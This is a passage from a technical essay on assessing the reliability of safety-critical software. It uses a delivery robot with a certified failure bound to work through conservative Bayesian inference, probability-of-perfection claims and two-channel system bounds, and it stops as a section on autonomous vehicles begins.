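1. If they are wrong, the system is certain to pass the tests. If they are right, it has a 59% chance. Passing therefore raises the probability that they are wrong from 20% to 30%.
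2. If they are wrong, the system is also certain to pass verification. If they are right, a system that has passed the tests has a 78% chance. Passing verification raises the probability that they are wrong from 30% to 35%.
3. If they are wrong, neither result is evidence about the system, and the chance that its pfd is above 1 in 1,000 stays at 29%. If they are right, the tests have already cut that chance to 0.06%, which leaves verification almost nothing to improve.

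Almost all the remaining doubt comes from the possibility that the specification and oracle are wrong, which verification makes more likely. The two legs together still leave less doubt than the 21% there was before any evidence.

Littlewood and Wright also used a computer search to find an extreme example, in which confidence in the claim starts at 80.0%. Successful verification alone raises it to 96.6%, and 10,006 failure-free demands alone raise it to 99.96%. With both, it is only 96.7%, so adding the verification to the tests multiplies the doubt by almost 90. The assessor is almost certain that the specification is correct, but gives the system only about a 1% chance of being perfect. Verification against a correct specification catches nearly every imperfect system, so a pass is very surprising. A wrong specification would explain the pass, and the probability that the specification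 is wrong rises from 0.04% after the tests to 3.7% after the verification.

A single leg can have the same effect. With another set of beliefs, 17,921 demands without a failure reduced confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%. Such a long run without failures made a defective oracle more likely, which in turn made a wrong specification and a worse system more likely.

Given these beliefs, the loss of confidence is rational because it follows from Bayes' rule. The final confidence is the same whichever result arrives first. In the extreme example, a company that had both results but reported only the tests would claim 99.96% confidence when its evidence supported 96.7%.

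It is less clear that real experts hold such beliefs. Littlewood and Wright take no position on this, but accept that some values in the extreme example, such as the near-certainty about the specification, seem unrealistic. The result also depends partly on their pessimistic assumptions, including that a system is certain to pass verification against a wrong specification. In the last row of the table, successful verification would lower the doubt if the chance of passing were below about 78%. The chance could easily be higher than that if the specification leaves out a hazard, because the proof doesn't refer to the hazard. If the specification contradicts the program, verification would usually fail.

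An assessor can therefore check for this problem by estimating how often a leg would succeed if its assumptions were false. Littlewood and Wright found no example of the reverse effect, in which successful tests lower the confidence already gained from successful verification, and they suspect their model does not allow one. They also warn against relying on software that calculates a single answer from a network of this kind, because they noticed these effects only by working out the formulas, even though their model was much simpler than a real safety case.

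### One simulator for both legs

Suppose the engineer uses the delivery robot's plant model both for the certificate and as a simulator, in which the robot completes 4.6 million missions without a failure. The argument that P is at most 1 in 1,000,000 nominally has a proof leg and a testing leg, but most possible errors affect both legs.

| Source of doubt | Shared by both legs? | What a separate testing leg would need |
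|---|---|---|
| Motors, friction and other dynamics | Yes | Missions with the real robot |
| Strength and clustering of gusts | Yes | Outdoor missions in every season |
| Camera errors | Yes | The real camera, in the light it will meet in use |
| Starting positions | Yes | Ordinary staff setting the robot down as they would at work |
| List of unsafe states | Yes, if the simulator uses it to detect failures | Observers who record any harm or obstruction, whether or not it is on the list |
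| Timing of the robot's software | Yes, unless the simulated missions run on the robot's own computer | The robot's own computer |
| Program that checks the certificate | No | Nothing more |

If 0.8 percentage points of the 1% doubt come from shared sources and 0.2 from the program that checks the certificate, then r is 0.8%, a is 1%, and the doubt after both legs is 0.01 × 0.2% + 0.8%, or about 0.8%. The simulated missions are a useful check on the proof, but they do not reduce the doubt about the plant model. An assessor who treated the legs as independent, with 1% doubt about each, would calculate a doubt of 0.01%, which is about 80 times too low.

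A second simulator would help if another team built it from different data. It need not repeat the first team's mistakes about friction, for example, although both teams might forget wet leaves on ramps. The second team would also need its own evidence of how often each situation arises. May, Hughes and Lunn (1995), in *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software*, point out that when a plant model supplies the inputs for statistical tests, each input must be one that the real plant could produce, and the inputs together must follow the distribution found in operation. If both simulators take their gusts from the same weather station, both may get the distribution of gusts wrong in the same way.

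Real missions avoid more of the shared doubts, but they can still share some. The earlier result of about 2 in 10,000 came from 4,602 street missions whose assumptions were independent of the certificate's. Suppose instead that the observers use the engineer's list of unsafe states and all the missions take place in June, when strong gusts are rare. If these shared weaknesses account for half of the 1% doubt, r is 0.5%, and the doubt about the backup claim is also about 0.5%. The bound on failure for the next mission rises to about 5 in 1,000, roughly 24 times the earlier result. More June missions with the same list would hardly lower the bound, because they reduce a but not r.

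## Conservative Bayesian inference: updating the doubt with failure-free missions

Suppose the delivery robot completes n missions on real streets without a failure. Assume also that the mix of conditions matches real use and that observers would have noticed any failure. To combine this record with the certificate by Bayes' rule, the assessor needs a complete prior for P, but has stated only that P is at most ε with probability 1 − δ.

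Many priors fit that belief, and they can respond very differently to the same evidence. If the prior puts the 1% doubt on a failure rate of one in ten missions, the doubt nearly disappears after 1,000 failure-free missions. If the prior puts it on a rate of two in a million, the doubt stays at almost exactly 1%.

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) updates every prior that fits the stated belief and reports the most pessimistic result. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) defend the method in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced…* on the practical grounds that an assessor can argue for a single probability much more easily than for a complete prior.

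CBI also gives the joint effect of test drives on the doubt δ and on u, the likely failure probability when the certificate is wrong.

### Why the worst prior has two points

Before any missions, the most pessimistic prior puts weight 1 − δ on P = ε and weight δ on P = 1. A single success rules out P = 1, so this prior would then give an expected failure probability of exactly ε and leave no doubt about the certified bound. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) warn more generally in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that a prior that implies poor reliability can produce optimistic conclusions once the system has worked a few times.

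Bishop and colleagues proved that the worst prior after n failure-free missions still has only two points, though the upper one moves. Let S = 1 − P be the probability that a mission succeeds, and let E[ ] stand for an average over the prior. After n successes, the expected failure probability is

1 − E[Sⁿ⁺¹] / E[Sⁿ].

The proof starts from any prior that fits the stated belief and replaces it with a two-point prior that is at least as bad:

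1. Split the prior at ε into a favourable part with weight 1 − δ and a doubtful part with weight δ.
2. In each part, find the single value s for which sⁿ⁺¹ equals the average of Sⁿ⁺¹ over that part. Moving all the part's weight to s leaves E[Sⁿ⁺¹] unchanged.
3. By Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of curved functions, sⁿ is at least as large as the average of Sⁿ over that part. The move can therefore only increase E[Sⁿ], which lowers the ratio and raises the expected failure probability.

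An example shows why concentrating the weight is pessimistic. Suppose a robot either always succeeds or always fails, with equal probability. One success proves that it always succeeds, so the expected failure probability drops to 0. The replacement prior puts all the weight at s = 0.707. The expected failure probability then stays at 29% however many successes follow, because evidence can't separate good possibilities from bad ones when the prior contains only one possibility.

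Raising the favourable point increases the expected failure probability in two ways. The robot is more likely to fail if P is at that point, and a failure-free record is less likely there, which shifts weight to the doubtful point. The worst case therefore puts the favourable point at ε, the highest value the belief allows.

Raising the doubtful point, z, has two opposing effects. The robot is worse if P equals z, but a clean record makes that value less credible. The effects balance at

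z = (1 + nh) / (n + 1),

where h is the resulting expected failure probability. For 1,000 missions in the running example, z is about 1 in 1,000. This is the kind of robot that would typically have failed about once in the record, so it is bad enough to matter and has still had a fair chance (37%) of getting through without a failure.

### A simple formula for the expected failure probability

With weight 1 − δ at ε and δ at z, Bayes' rule gives

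h = [(1 − δ)ε(1 − ε)ⁿ + δz(1 − z)ⁿ] / [(1 − δ)(1 − ε)ⁿ + δ(1 − z)ⁿ].

Finding z exactly takes a computer, but a slightly higher bound needs only a calculator. The amount by which h exceeds ε is z − ε multiplied by the updated weight of z. Dropping the second term of the denominator can only increase that weight, so the excess is at most

δ/(1 − δ) × (z − ε) × [(1 − z)/(1 − ε)]ⁿ.

Now write w for (z − ε)/(1 − ε). The last factor becomes (1 − w)ⁿ, and z − ε is at most w. Since 1 − w is never more than e⁻ʷ, where e is about 2.718, the product w(1 − w)ⁿ is at most we⁻ⁿʷ. That expression is largest at w = 1/n, where it equals 1/(en). The expected failure probability is therefore at most

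ε + δ/((1 − δ)en).

Bishop and colleagues give exact values for an expert who is 99% confident that a system's pfd is at most 0.0005. The worst-case expected pfd is 0.010495 before testing, by the earlier formula x + y − xy, and falls to 0.000573 after 50 failure-free demands. The simple formula gives nearly the same result after testing, 0.0005 + 0.000074 = 0.000574.

In the running example, the first clean mission cuts the bound from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 400, because it rules out a robot that always fails. The table gives the simple formula's results for longer records, in millionths. For comparison, the last column gives the expected failure probability under a uniform prior with no certificate, which is 1/(n + 2).

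| Failure-free missions | Certificate with 1% doubt | Certificate with 5% doubt | Testing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 373 | 1,937 | 83,333 |
| 100 | 38 | 195 | 9,804 |
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 20 | 998 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 1.04 | 1.2 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.004 | 1.02 | 1 |

After 1,000 failure-free missions, the bound with 1% doubt is 4.7 in a million. Before any missions, an assessor who could justify u = 1 in 1,000 had a bound of 11 in a million. The mission record therefore gives a tighter bound without any separate argument for u.

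Failure-free missions can also make a disagreement about the doubt δ less important. Suppose the regulator allows a failure probability of 20 in a million and the experts put δ anywhere from 1% to 5%. Rearranging the formula shows that the robot needs about 200 failure-free missions if δ is 1% and about 1,020 if it is 5%. Running the extra 800 or so missions may cost the company less than resolving the disagreement.

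However, the result still depends mostly on the assessor's initial 99% confidence in the certificate. A thousand failure-free missions make high failure rates unlikely, but they provide almost no direct evidence about rates near 1 in a million. If only 90% confidence was justified, the bound after those missions would be 42 in a million instead of 4.7.

No record, however long, brings the bound below ε. The assessor has not said how the favourable 99% of the probability is distributed between 0 and ε, so the worst-case prior puts all of it at ε. A uniform prior has no such floor, and after more than a million missions testing alone gives a lower figure than the certificate and record combined. Bishop and colleagues accept that a real expert would probably find the floor too pessimistic after a very long clean record. They suggest the expert could state a second belief about a tighter bound,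 but add that experts are poor at judging the extremes of a distribution.

### Confidence grows much more slowly

A regulator may instead require a given level of confidence that P is below some limit L. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) defines the conservative value of this confidence as the lowest that any prior consistent with the stated beliefs would give after the tests. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, derived the prior that gives this lowest value, mainly for use with autonomous vehicles.

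If L is above ε and there have been no failures, the favourable weight again sits at ε, but the doubtful weight now sits just above L. A robot there violates the limit, and of all the robots that do, it is the most likely to have produced a clean record. The confidence that P is at most L is then

(1 − δ)(1 − ε)ⁿ / [(1 − δ)(1 − ε)ⁿ + δ(1 − L)ⁿ].

For a required confidence c, the number of missions is approximately

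n = ln[cδ / ((1 − c)(1 − δ))] / (L − ε),

where ln is the natural logarithm. In the running example, the assessor starts with 99% confidence that P is at most 1 in 100,000, because any P below 1 in 1,000,000 also meets the weaker limit. To raise this to 99.9%, the logarithm is 2.31 and L − ε is 9 in a million, which gives about 257,000 failure-free missions. Testing alone, with a uniform prior, takes about 691,000.

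| Limit on P, to be claimed with 99.9% confidence | Missions with the certificate and 1% doubt | Missions from testing alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 | 6,900 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 257,000 | 691,000 |
| 1 in 500,000 | 2.3 million | 3.5 million |
| 1 in 900,000 | 21 million | 6.2 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | No number is enough | 6.9 million |

The certificate reduces the testing needed by about two-thirds for the weaker limits, but for limits close to ε the assessor seems better off without it. The prior probability assigned to failure rates above ε could all be at a value such as 1.0001 in a million. A robot with that failure rate is almost exactly as likely to produce a failure-free record as one at ε, so confidence in the certified bound stays at 99% however many missions succeed. Confidence in any limit below ε is zero, because the rest of the prior probability could all be at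 ε.

An assessor who begins with a uniform prior has only one-in-a-million confidence in the bound, yet eventually reaches 99.9%, while one who begins with 99% confidence never does. The difference arises because a uniform prior rests on a strong assumption. Its weight is spread evenly, so hardly any lies just above 1 in 1,000,000, where failure-free missions could not rule it out. The assessor with the certificate has not assumed this. If there is evidence for such an assumption, the assessor can add it as a further belief, and the worst case will improve.

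Expected failure probability and confidence respond so differently because confidence depends only on whether P exceeds the certified bound ε, while the expected failure probability also depends on how far P exceeds it. A robot with P at 1.1 in a million and one that fails every tenth mission both count simply as violations when confidence is calculated. The expected failure probability hardly changes if the doubtful robot is only slightly worse than ε. An insurer estimating the cost of a fleet should therefore ask for the expected value. A regulator whose rule sets a limit on P may need the confidence, and would do well to set that limit some way above ε.

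### A prior that is worst for one question only

The table shows where the worst prior puts the doubtful 1% after 1,000 clean missions, depending on what the assessor wants to know.

| Question | Worst value of P for the doubtful 1% | Most pessimistic answer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is the next mission to fail? | About 1 in 1,000 | 4.7 in a million |
| How likely is at least one failure in the next 1,000 missions? | About 1 in 1,400 | 0.35% |
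| How confident can the assessor be that P is at most 1 in 100,000? | Just above 1 in 100,000 | 99.01% |
| How confident can the assessor be that P is at most 1 in 1,000,000? | Just above 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% |

An assessor who uses the prior from one row to answer the question in another will be too optimistic. If the prior places the doubt at a failure probability just above 1 in 100,000, the expected failure probability is only 1.1 in a million, less than a quarter of the correct bound. If it places the doubt at 1 in 1,000, the failure-free missions reduce the doubt to 0.37%, and the assessor would claim 99.63% confidence that P is at most 1 in 100,000 instead of 99.01%.

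The second error becomes extreme as the record grows. After 257,000 clean missions, the prior that maximises the expected failure probability places its doubtful weight at a failure probability of about 5 in a million. That is below the limit of 1 in 100,000, so the same mistake would yield 100% confidence, although the correct figure is 99.9%. Zhao and colleagues show errors in both directions with their own examples, and conclude that good intentions are not enough to make an assessment conservative, so each measure needs its own theorem.

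The worst prior also changes with the length of the record, which matters if an assessor updates in stages. Suppose the assessor applies the method after 500 missions, finds that the worst prior now has a doubt of 0.37%, and uses this as the δ for the next 500. The final bound is 3.7 in a million, which is too low because another prior that fits the original belief gives 4.7 in a million. The safe procedure is to start from the original 1% doubt each time and apply the formula to the whole record.

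Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, argue that the assessor's actual beliefs are the constraints, such as "99% at or below ε", and that the two-point prior is only the most cautious reading of them for one question and one record. This is their reply to the objections that nobody believes P is either exactly 1 in 1,000,000 or about 1 in 1,000, and that a prior should not depend on evidence that came after it. They describe the method's conservatism as "relative, not absolute".

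### One failure in a thousand missions

Suppose that one of the robot's 1,000 missions ends in failure. The likelihood of this record is proportional to P(1 − P)⁹⁹⁹, which is highest when P is 1 in 1,000. The prior that gives the least confidence in the certified bound therefore puts the doubtful 1% at that value. If the favourable 99% is at ε, the confidence falls to about 21%, which matches the 79% doubt in the discussion of proof legs. That discussion assumed a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 if the certified bound were false, which turns out to be the worst case.

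But after a failure, ε is no longer the worst place for the favourable weight. A failure is less likely if P is smaller, so it is stronger evidence against smaller values of P, and it is impossible if P is 0. The stated belief allows all of the favourable weight to be at 0, in which case a single failure eliminates it and the confidence falls to zero.

To avoid this result, the assessor needs a reason to believe that P cannot be below some positive value. Zhao and colleagues assume such a lower limit because hardware, such as a tyre or an engine, can always fail. If the delivery robot's wheels and motors alone cause at least one failure per 10 million missions, the confidence in ε after the single failure is about 2.6%. This is far below 21% because the worst prior now puts the favourable weight at the lower limit. Once the record reaches about 2.6 million missions with only one failure,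 the worst prior puts this weight at ε again.

After a failure, confidence in even a weaker claim takes many missions to recover. Before the first mission, the assessor was 99% confident that P was at most 1 in 100,000. With one failure and the same lower limit, the robot must complete about 465,000 missions in total, with no further failures, before that confidence returns to 99%.

The bound on the expected failure probability behaves similarly. Without a lower limit, one failure eliminates the favourable weight, and the worst prior can then place the doubtful weight arbitrarily close to P = 1. The bound is therefore 1, even though the other 999 missions succeeded. With the limit of one in 10 million, the bound is about 3.9 in 1,000, roughly four times the observed failure rate.

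Salako and Muhammad expect readers to find a bound of 1 too pessimistic for a system that has almost always worked. They answer that the method can be only as pessimistic as the stated beliefs and the record allow. An assessor who finds the result absurd must hold some further belief, and should state it and support it with evidence.

Engineers would normally repair the fault after a failure. Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to keep the whole record, count the failure, and assume the repair changed nothing than to discard the record and start the test again.

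### Robust Bayesian analysis

Statisticians in other fields also use sets of priors. In robust Bayesian analysis, they calculate the highest and lowest results that any prior in the set can give. If the two are close, the choice of prior from the set hardly affects the result.

The running example does badly on this test. After 1,000 clean missions, the expected failure probability could be anywhere from 0 to 4.7 in a million. It is 0 if the favourable weight is at P = 0 and the doubtful weight is at P = 1, because the clean record rules out P = 1. But a regulator who allows 20 in a million does not need a narrow range, since every prior in the set meets that requirement. CBI calculates only the unfavourable end of the range and compares it with the acceptable level.

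Salako and Muhammad relate this to conditional Γ-maximin, a rule from decision theory for choosing the action whose worst expected result is best. Accepting the system is worth the probability that it survives its future missions, and rejecting it is worth the lowest survival probability that the assessor would tolerate. The assessor therefore accepts only if the survival probability under the worst prior is at least this tolerable minimum.

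Another related approach, imprecise probability, lets people state ranges instead of exact probabilities, such as the experts' range of 0.5% to 5% for δ. After 1,000 failure-free missions, this range gives bounds from 2.8 to 20 in a million, and a cautious assessor would use the higher one. *Valid and efficient possibilistic structure learning in Gaussian linear regression* (2025) explains that assuming only that the right prior lies somewhere in a set, rather than that one particular prior is right, leads to weaker conclusions.

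### Adding further beliefs

Until recently, researchers using conservative Bayesian inference wrote a new proof for each combination of beliefs, evidence and measure. Salako and Muhammad found a general solution for one important measure, the probability that a system will survive its next m demands. Their solution lets the assessor divide the possible values of P into any number of intervals and state a probability for each, and it also applies when the record includes failures.

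When there are no failures, their solution depends on a single value of P, the "attractor". The worst prior puts the weight in each interval at the point closest to the attractor. That point is the upper end for intervals below the attractor, the lower end for intervals above it, and the attractor itself for the interval that contains it. With one stated belief and one future mission, this prior is the two-point prior of Bishop and colleagues, and the attractor is z.

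The general solution shows how much the assessor could gain from a second belief. Suppose the certificate is known to be loose, and the assessor is 50% confident that P is at most 1 in 10 million, as well as 99% confident that it is at most 1 in a million. After 1,000 failure-free missions, the attractor is near 1 in 1,000, and the expected failure probability is at most 4.2 in a million, compared with 4.7 in a million using the 99% belief alone. After a million failure-free missions, it is at most 0.36 in a million, well below the floor of 1 in a million that the 99% belief alone would give. The second belief helps little in the first months of operation, when almost all the risk comes from the doubtful 1%, but it is valuable for a large fleet with a long failure-free record.

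If there have been failures, a second special value, the "repeller", lies below the observed failure rate. The worst-case prior moves weight away from it and always puts the lowest interval's weight at P = 0, where a single failure eliminates it. With only two intervals, such as "up to ε" and "above ε", no weight is left to balance the doubtful weight above ε, and the survival probability is zero. Salako and Muhammad therefore require at least three intervals when there have been failures. In practice, the assessor needs evidence that the system is very reliable but not perfect.

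Salako and Muhammad also measured how much a conventional uniform prior assumes. Under that prior, the probability that P is below 1 in 1,000,000 is 1 in 1,000,000, and the probability that it is below 1 in 10,000 is 1 in 10,000. They kept only those two probabilities from the uniform prior. The table gives the total number of demands then needed before the assessor can claim a 99% probability that the next 46 will succeed.

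| Failures so far | Total demands with the full uniform prior | Total demands with only the two stated beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 5 | 27,734 | 147,800 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

The cautious assessor needs about ten times as much testing if there are no failures, and between five and six times as much if there are some. Both columns use the same evidence and the same two stated probabilities, so the whole difference comes from the shape of the uniform prior within the three intervals, which an assessor seldom has evidence for. If the assessor divides the range into more and narrower intervals, the conservative answer approaches the conventional one.

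Littlewood and colleagues describe choosing how many beliefs to state as a compromise, since each one makes the bound less pessimistic but needs its own justification. Salako and Muhammad leave open how best to obtain such beliefs from varied evidence, and suggest giving a range for each probability instead of an exact figure. Bishop and colleagues think some beliefs are easier to defend than others. An expert may struggle to say how likely P is to be below 1 in 10 million, but could more easily argue that a simple, formally verified system has some chance of containing no faults.

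## Claims that a system may never fail

Reliability researchers call a system perfect if it will never fail in its stated conditions of use. Nobody can be certain of that, so the assessor states a probability of perfection, θ. An assessor who gives a simple program a θ of 50% thinks there is an even chance that its failure probability, P, is exactly zero. With such a belief, a long failure-free record can bring the bound on the expected failure probability below ε, which was impossible with only the single belief in the certificate.

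### Perfection, reliability and correctness

The difference between a perfect system and a very reliable one matters more the longer the system runs. *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) gives an example. For 99% confidence that a system will survive 100 demands, its probability of failure on each demand must be no more than about 1 in 10,000. For 10,000 demands, it must be no more than about 1 in 1,000,000. An assessor who is 99% confident that the system is perfect can be at least 99% confident that it will survive any number of demands.

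Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, write the probability of surviving n demands as

θ + (1 − θ)(1 − f)ⁿ,

where f is the failure probability if the software has faults. The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but θ stays. They think this explains how regulators certify airliner software. The requirement is that no catastrophic failure should be expected in the whole life of an aircraft type, which may mean a billion flights, and there may be only about 1,000 test flights beforehand. Most assurance work consists of examining requirements and code. It can't measure a failure rate, but it can raise θ. The regulator then needs confidence only in the first few months with a few aircraft, and a clean record from those months supports the next few with a larger fleet. With θ at 90% and the worst possible f, the chance of repeating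 a clean record is at least 97.4%, and the chance of surviving a period ten times as long is at least 92.7%. Rushby and colleagues offered the account as a hypothesis and proposed asking certifiers whether they found it plausible.

Perfection is also different from correctness. A program is correct if it meets its requirements, which are often detailed and sometimes wrong. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, use "perfection" to mean only the absence of critical failures. A brake program that writes the wrong time in its log is incorrect but may still be perfect in this sense. A program that provably meets its specification could still fail critically if the specification omits a hazard.

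### How belief in perfection lowers the bound

Bishop and colleagues add a second belief, that P = 0 with probability θ, to the assessor's earlier belief that P is at most ε with probability 1 − δ. Before any missions, the worst prior has three points: weight θ at P = 0, weight 1 − δ − θ at ε, and weight δ at 1. The new belief barely lowers the bound at this stage. In the running example, a θ of 50% lowers the bound of 10,001 millionths by half a millionth.

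After n failure-free missions, the doubtful weight moves down to a value z, as it did with the two-point prior, and the expected failure probability is

[(1 − δ − θ)ε(1 − ε)ⁿ + δz(1 − z)ⁿ] / [θ + (1 − δ − θ)(1 − ε)ⁿ + δ(1 − z)ⁿ].

A perfect robot is certain to complete a million missions, while one with failure rate ε has only a 37% chance. A long record without failures therefore shifts probability from ε to 0, and the bound falls below ε.

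The formula needs a correction for very long records. Bishop and colleagues keep the middle weight at ε for every n, but with θ at 50%, that position gives the highest bound only up to about 1.3 million missions. After that, a failure probability somewhat below ε gives a higher bound, because a robot with that lower probability is much more likely to have survived so long. Salako and Muhammad's attractor rule puts the weight at this lower probability. At 10 million missions, leaving the weight at ε would make the bound about 600 times too low. The table, in millionths, uses the corrected position.

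| Failure-free missions | θ = 0 | θ = 10% | θ = 50% | θ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| 10,000,000 | 1.0 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.004 |

Even a θ of 90% barely lowers the bound in the first thousand missions, but after 10 million missions a θ of only 10% lowers it to about a ninth of ε.

### Why testing barely supports perfection itself

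Bishop and colleagues also calculated how the probability of perfection grows, and concluded that enough clean demands bring it as close to certainty as anyone likes. But they used the prior that is worst for the expected failure probability, which is not the worst for this question. Zhao and colleagues found the one that is, in their 2015 paper. Their assessor states θ and a probability x that P is at least some value y. The worst prior puts all the remaining weight just above zero, where the system is imperfect but so reliable that no test could expose it. After n failure-free demands, the probability of perfection is at least

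θ / [1 − x + x(1 − y)ⁿ],

and this lower limit can never rise above θ/(1 − x). Suppose an assessor begins with 90% belief in perfection and a 5% probability that P is 1 in 1,000 or worse. Ten thousand clean demands raise the 90% to 94.7%, and further testing adds practically nothing.

Zhao and colleagues think few assessors would hold such a prior, since it concentrates probability on particular non-zero failure rates for no reason. If the assessor accepts only smooth, single-peaked beta distributions, the same tests give about 99.3%. The assessor has to make this restriction before seeing the results, and Zhao and colleagues accept that a regulator might reject the choice of beta distributions.

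The weak result matters less than it seems when deciding whether to operate a single robot. A robot with P just above zero is as safe in practice as a perfect one, and the record lowers the expected failure probability whichever of the two produced it. The distinction matters when another argument depends on the robot being perfect.

### Evidence from earlier systems

Manufacturers often argue that a new product is trustworthy because similar ones have worked. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, turn this into a calculation. They treat a development process as drawing products at random from all those it could produce. An unknown share, t, of these are perfect, and a further share, R, are imperfect but reliable enough to pass n tests. If k earlier products each have n failure-free demands behind them,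 the probability of that record is

(t + R)ᵏ.

The assessor therefore needs beliefs about t and R, but not about the whole spread of failure rates. Seven numbers are enough. In one example the assessor states the following:

- a 5% probability that t is below 90%
- a 5% probability that t is between 90% and 99%
- a 5% probability that R is below 0.9%
- certainty that R is below 0.95%

With ten clean earlier products, the doubt that t reaches 90% falls from 5% to 2.1%. With fifty, it falls to 0.05%.

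The ceiling on R is the number most likely to cause a dispute. If the assessor raises it to 9.99%, ten clean products increase the doubt slightly, to 5.2%. The worst case is then a process that makes just under 90% perfect products and hardly any unreliable ones. Such a process is more likely to produce clean records than one that makes more perfect products and a few bad ones. In an illustrative negotiation with fifty earlier products, a manufacturer and a regulator who disagreed mainly about this ceiling could end up with doubts of 0.05% and 11%.

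Few companies have fifty comparable products. The calculation also requires that the new product come from the same population, which is most plausible when one team uses the same methods on similar problems under similar deadlines. Extra tests on each product are a poor substitute for more products, because they show little about how much the process varies from one product to the next.

### A second channel that may be perfect

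Some safety systems have two channels, either of which can bring the machine to a safe state. Multiplying the channels' failure probabilities can understate how often both fail, because the same conditions can make both more likely to fail. Suppose 1% of missions encounter low sun, and each of two controllers fails on a tenth of those missions and on no others. Each controller fails on 1 mission in 1,000, so multiplying gives 1 in 1,000,000. But even if their failures are independent whenever the sun is low, both fail on 1 mission in 10,000. Experiments with independently written programs have likewise shown that engineers can't assume independent failures, because some demands are harder than others for everyone.

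Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem when one channel, B, is simple enough that it may be perfect. Let p be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a random demand, and let b be the probability that B is imperfect. If B is perfect the system cannot fail, so a failure requires both that A fails and that B is imperfect. The system's failure probability is therefore at most

p × b.

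The multiplication is valid because only one of the two events depends on the demand. Low sun can make A fail today, but whether B is perfect was settled when its engineers finished it. The bound is cautious because it assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear plant, where the primary system had about 100,000 lines of code and nobody thought it could plausibly be called faultless. The secondary system was simple enough that such a claim might have been possible.

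The independence holds only for given values of p and b, which the assessor doesn't know. Before the delivery robot's first mission, for example, the assessor might have 1% doubt about the certificate, with u = 1, and see a 10% probability that the emergency brake is imperfect. If the two doubts are unrelated, the brake cuts the bound from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. If the brake is imperfect whenever the plant model is wrong, because both rely on the same friction figure, the bound stays at about 1 in 100.

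Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, showed that an assessor can multiply the two claimed bounds and add the two doubts without assuming anything about how the beliefs are related. Suppose the assessor claims, with 1% doubt, that the controller fails on at most 1 mission in 1,000. Ten earlier brake programs support the claim that b is at most 10%, with 2.1% doubt. The robot then fails on at most 1 mission in 10,000, with at most 3.1% doubt.

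### Learned controllers and quasi-perfection

A certificate that accounts for random disturbances is not a claim that a neural controller is perfect. V must reach 1/(1 − p) on unsafe states, which would be infinite for a reach-avoid probability p of exactly 1. If the plant model includes normally distributed gusts, some possible gust is strong enough to tip the robot over, so an assessor who trusts the model must believe that the failure probability P is above zero. Worn tyres and failing motors lead to the same conclusion.

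*Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) offers a weaker concept that fits better. A channel is quasi-perfect if its probability of failure on demand is below a limit, η, low enough that the channel will probably never fail during the life of the system or fleet. A reactor protection system that receives two demands a year for 50 years needs an η of about 1 in 10,000 for a 99% chance of no failures.

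One delivery robot might complete 10,000 missions in its life. At the certified bound of 1 failure in 1,000,000 missions, it has a 99% chance of never failing, or 98% after allowing for the 1% doubt. A fleet of 1,000 such robots would complete 10 million missions, with up to ten failures expected even if the certificate is right. For the fleet to have the same 99% chance of never failing, η would have to be about 1 in a billion. The certificate can therefore support a claim of quasi-perfection for one robot but not for the fleet.

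Replacing perfection with quasi-perfection costs little in the calculations. In the previous section, 50% confidence that P is at most 1 in 10 million gave a bound of 0.36 in a million after a million clean missions, compared with 0.27 for 50% belief in perfection. The two-channel bound becomes

pb + η(1 − b),

where b is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect. With p at 1 in 1,000, b at 10% and η at 1 in 1,000,000, the extra term raises the bound by less than 1%. The new concept also removes a difficulty with testing. A long clean record cannot separate perfection from a minute failure rate, and the assessor no longer needs it to. Zhao and colleagues found that, for some combinations of beliefs, the resulting bounds respond better to new evidence and are less pessimistic.

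### Whether a complex system deserves any such belief

A critic can object that this reasoning should not be applied to a neural network. The case for believing in perfection rests on a simple, verified design, and a controller is far from simple when it has thousands of learned weights and steers by camera through streets its designers never saw. A θ of 10% for such a controller would be a guess, and the table shows how much a guess of that size can eventually lower the bound.

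This objection seems right about the network, but the assessor can place the belief in a simpler part of the robot. Some aircraft have simple monitors that check complex subsystems, and some pacemakers have a hardware safety core behind more complicated firmware. A program that brakes whenever an obstacle is within stopping distance might justify a substantial θ, provided it has its own sensor. Littlewood and Rushby point to a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, caused by a poor sensor-data filtering algorithm that had no diverse backup. If the delivery robot's brake relies on the controller's camera and low sun dazzles that camera, the brake is imperfect and b is close to 1. The argument also holds only if stopping is safe, which it isn't on tram tracks. A brake that stops the robot unnecessarily also adds failures that p × b leaves out.

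The assessor can also limit the belief to a narrow class of faults. Some kinds of program analysis can rule out a whole class. For example, an engineer could pass the network's output through a speed limiter and prove that no command to the motors exceeds 6 km/h, whatever the network produces. That proof does not depend on gusts or friction, so doubt about the plant model does not weaken it. But it covers only the commands, and a robot with weak motors could still roll down a ramp faster than 6 km/h.

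## Autonomous vehicles: what road miles and prior evidence support together

Most real operating records for machines with learned controllers come from driverless cars. Their engineers count miles instead of missions, so the pfm here is the probability of a death per mile. The standard for comparison is human driving in the United States, with roughly one death per 100 million miles.

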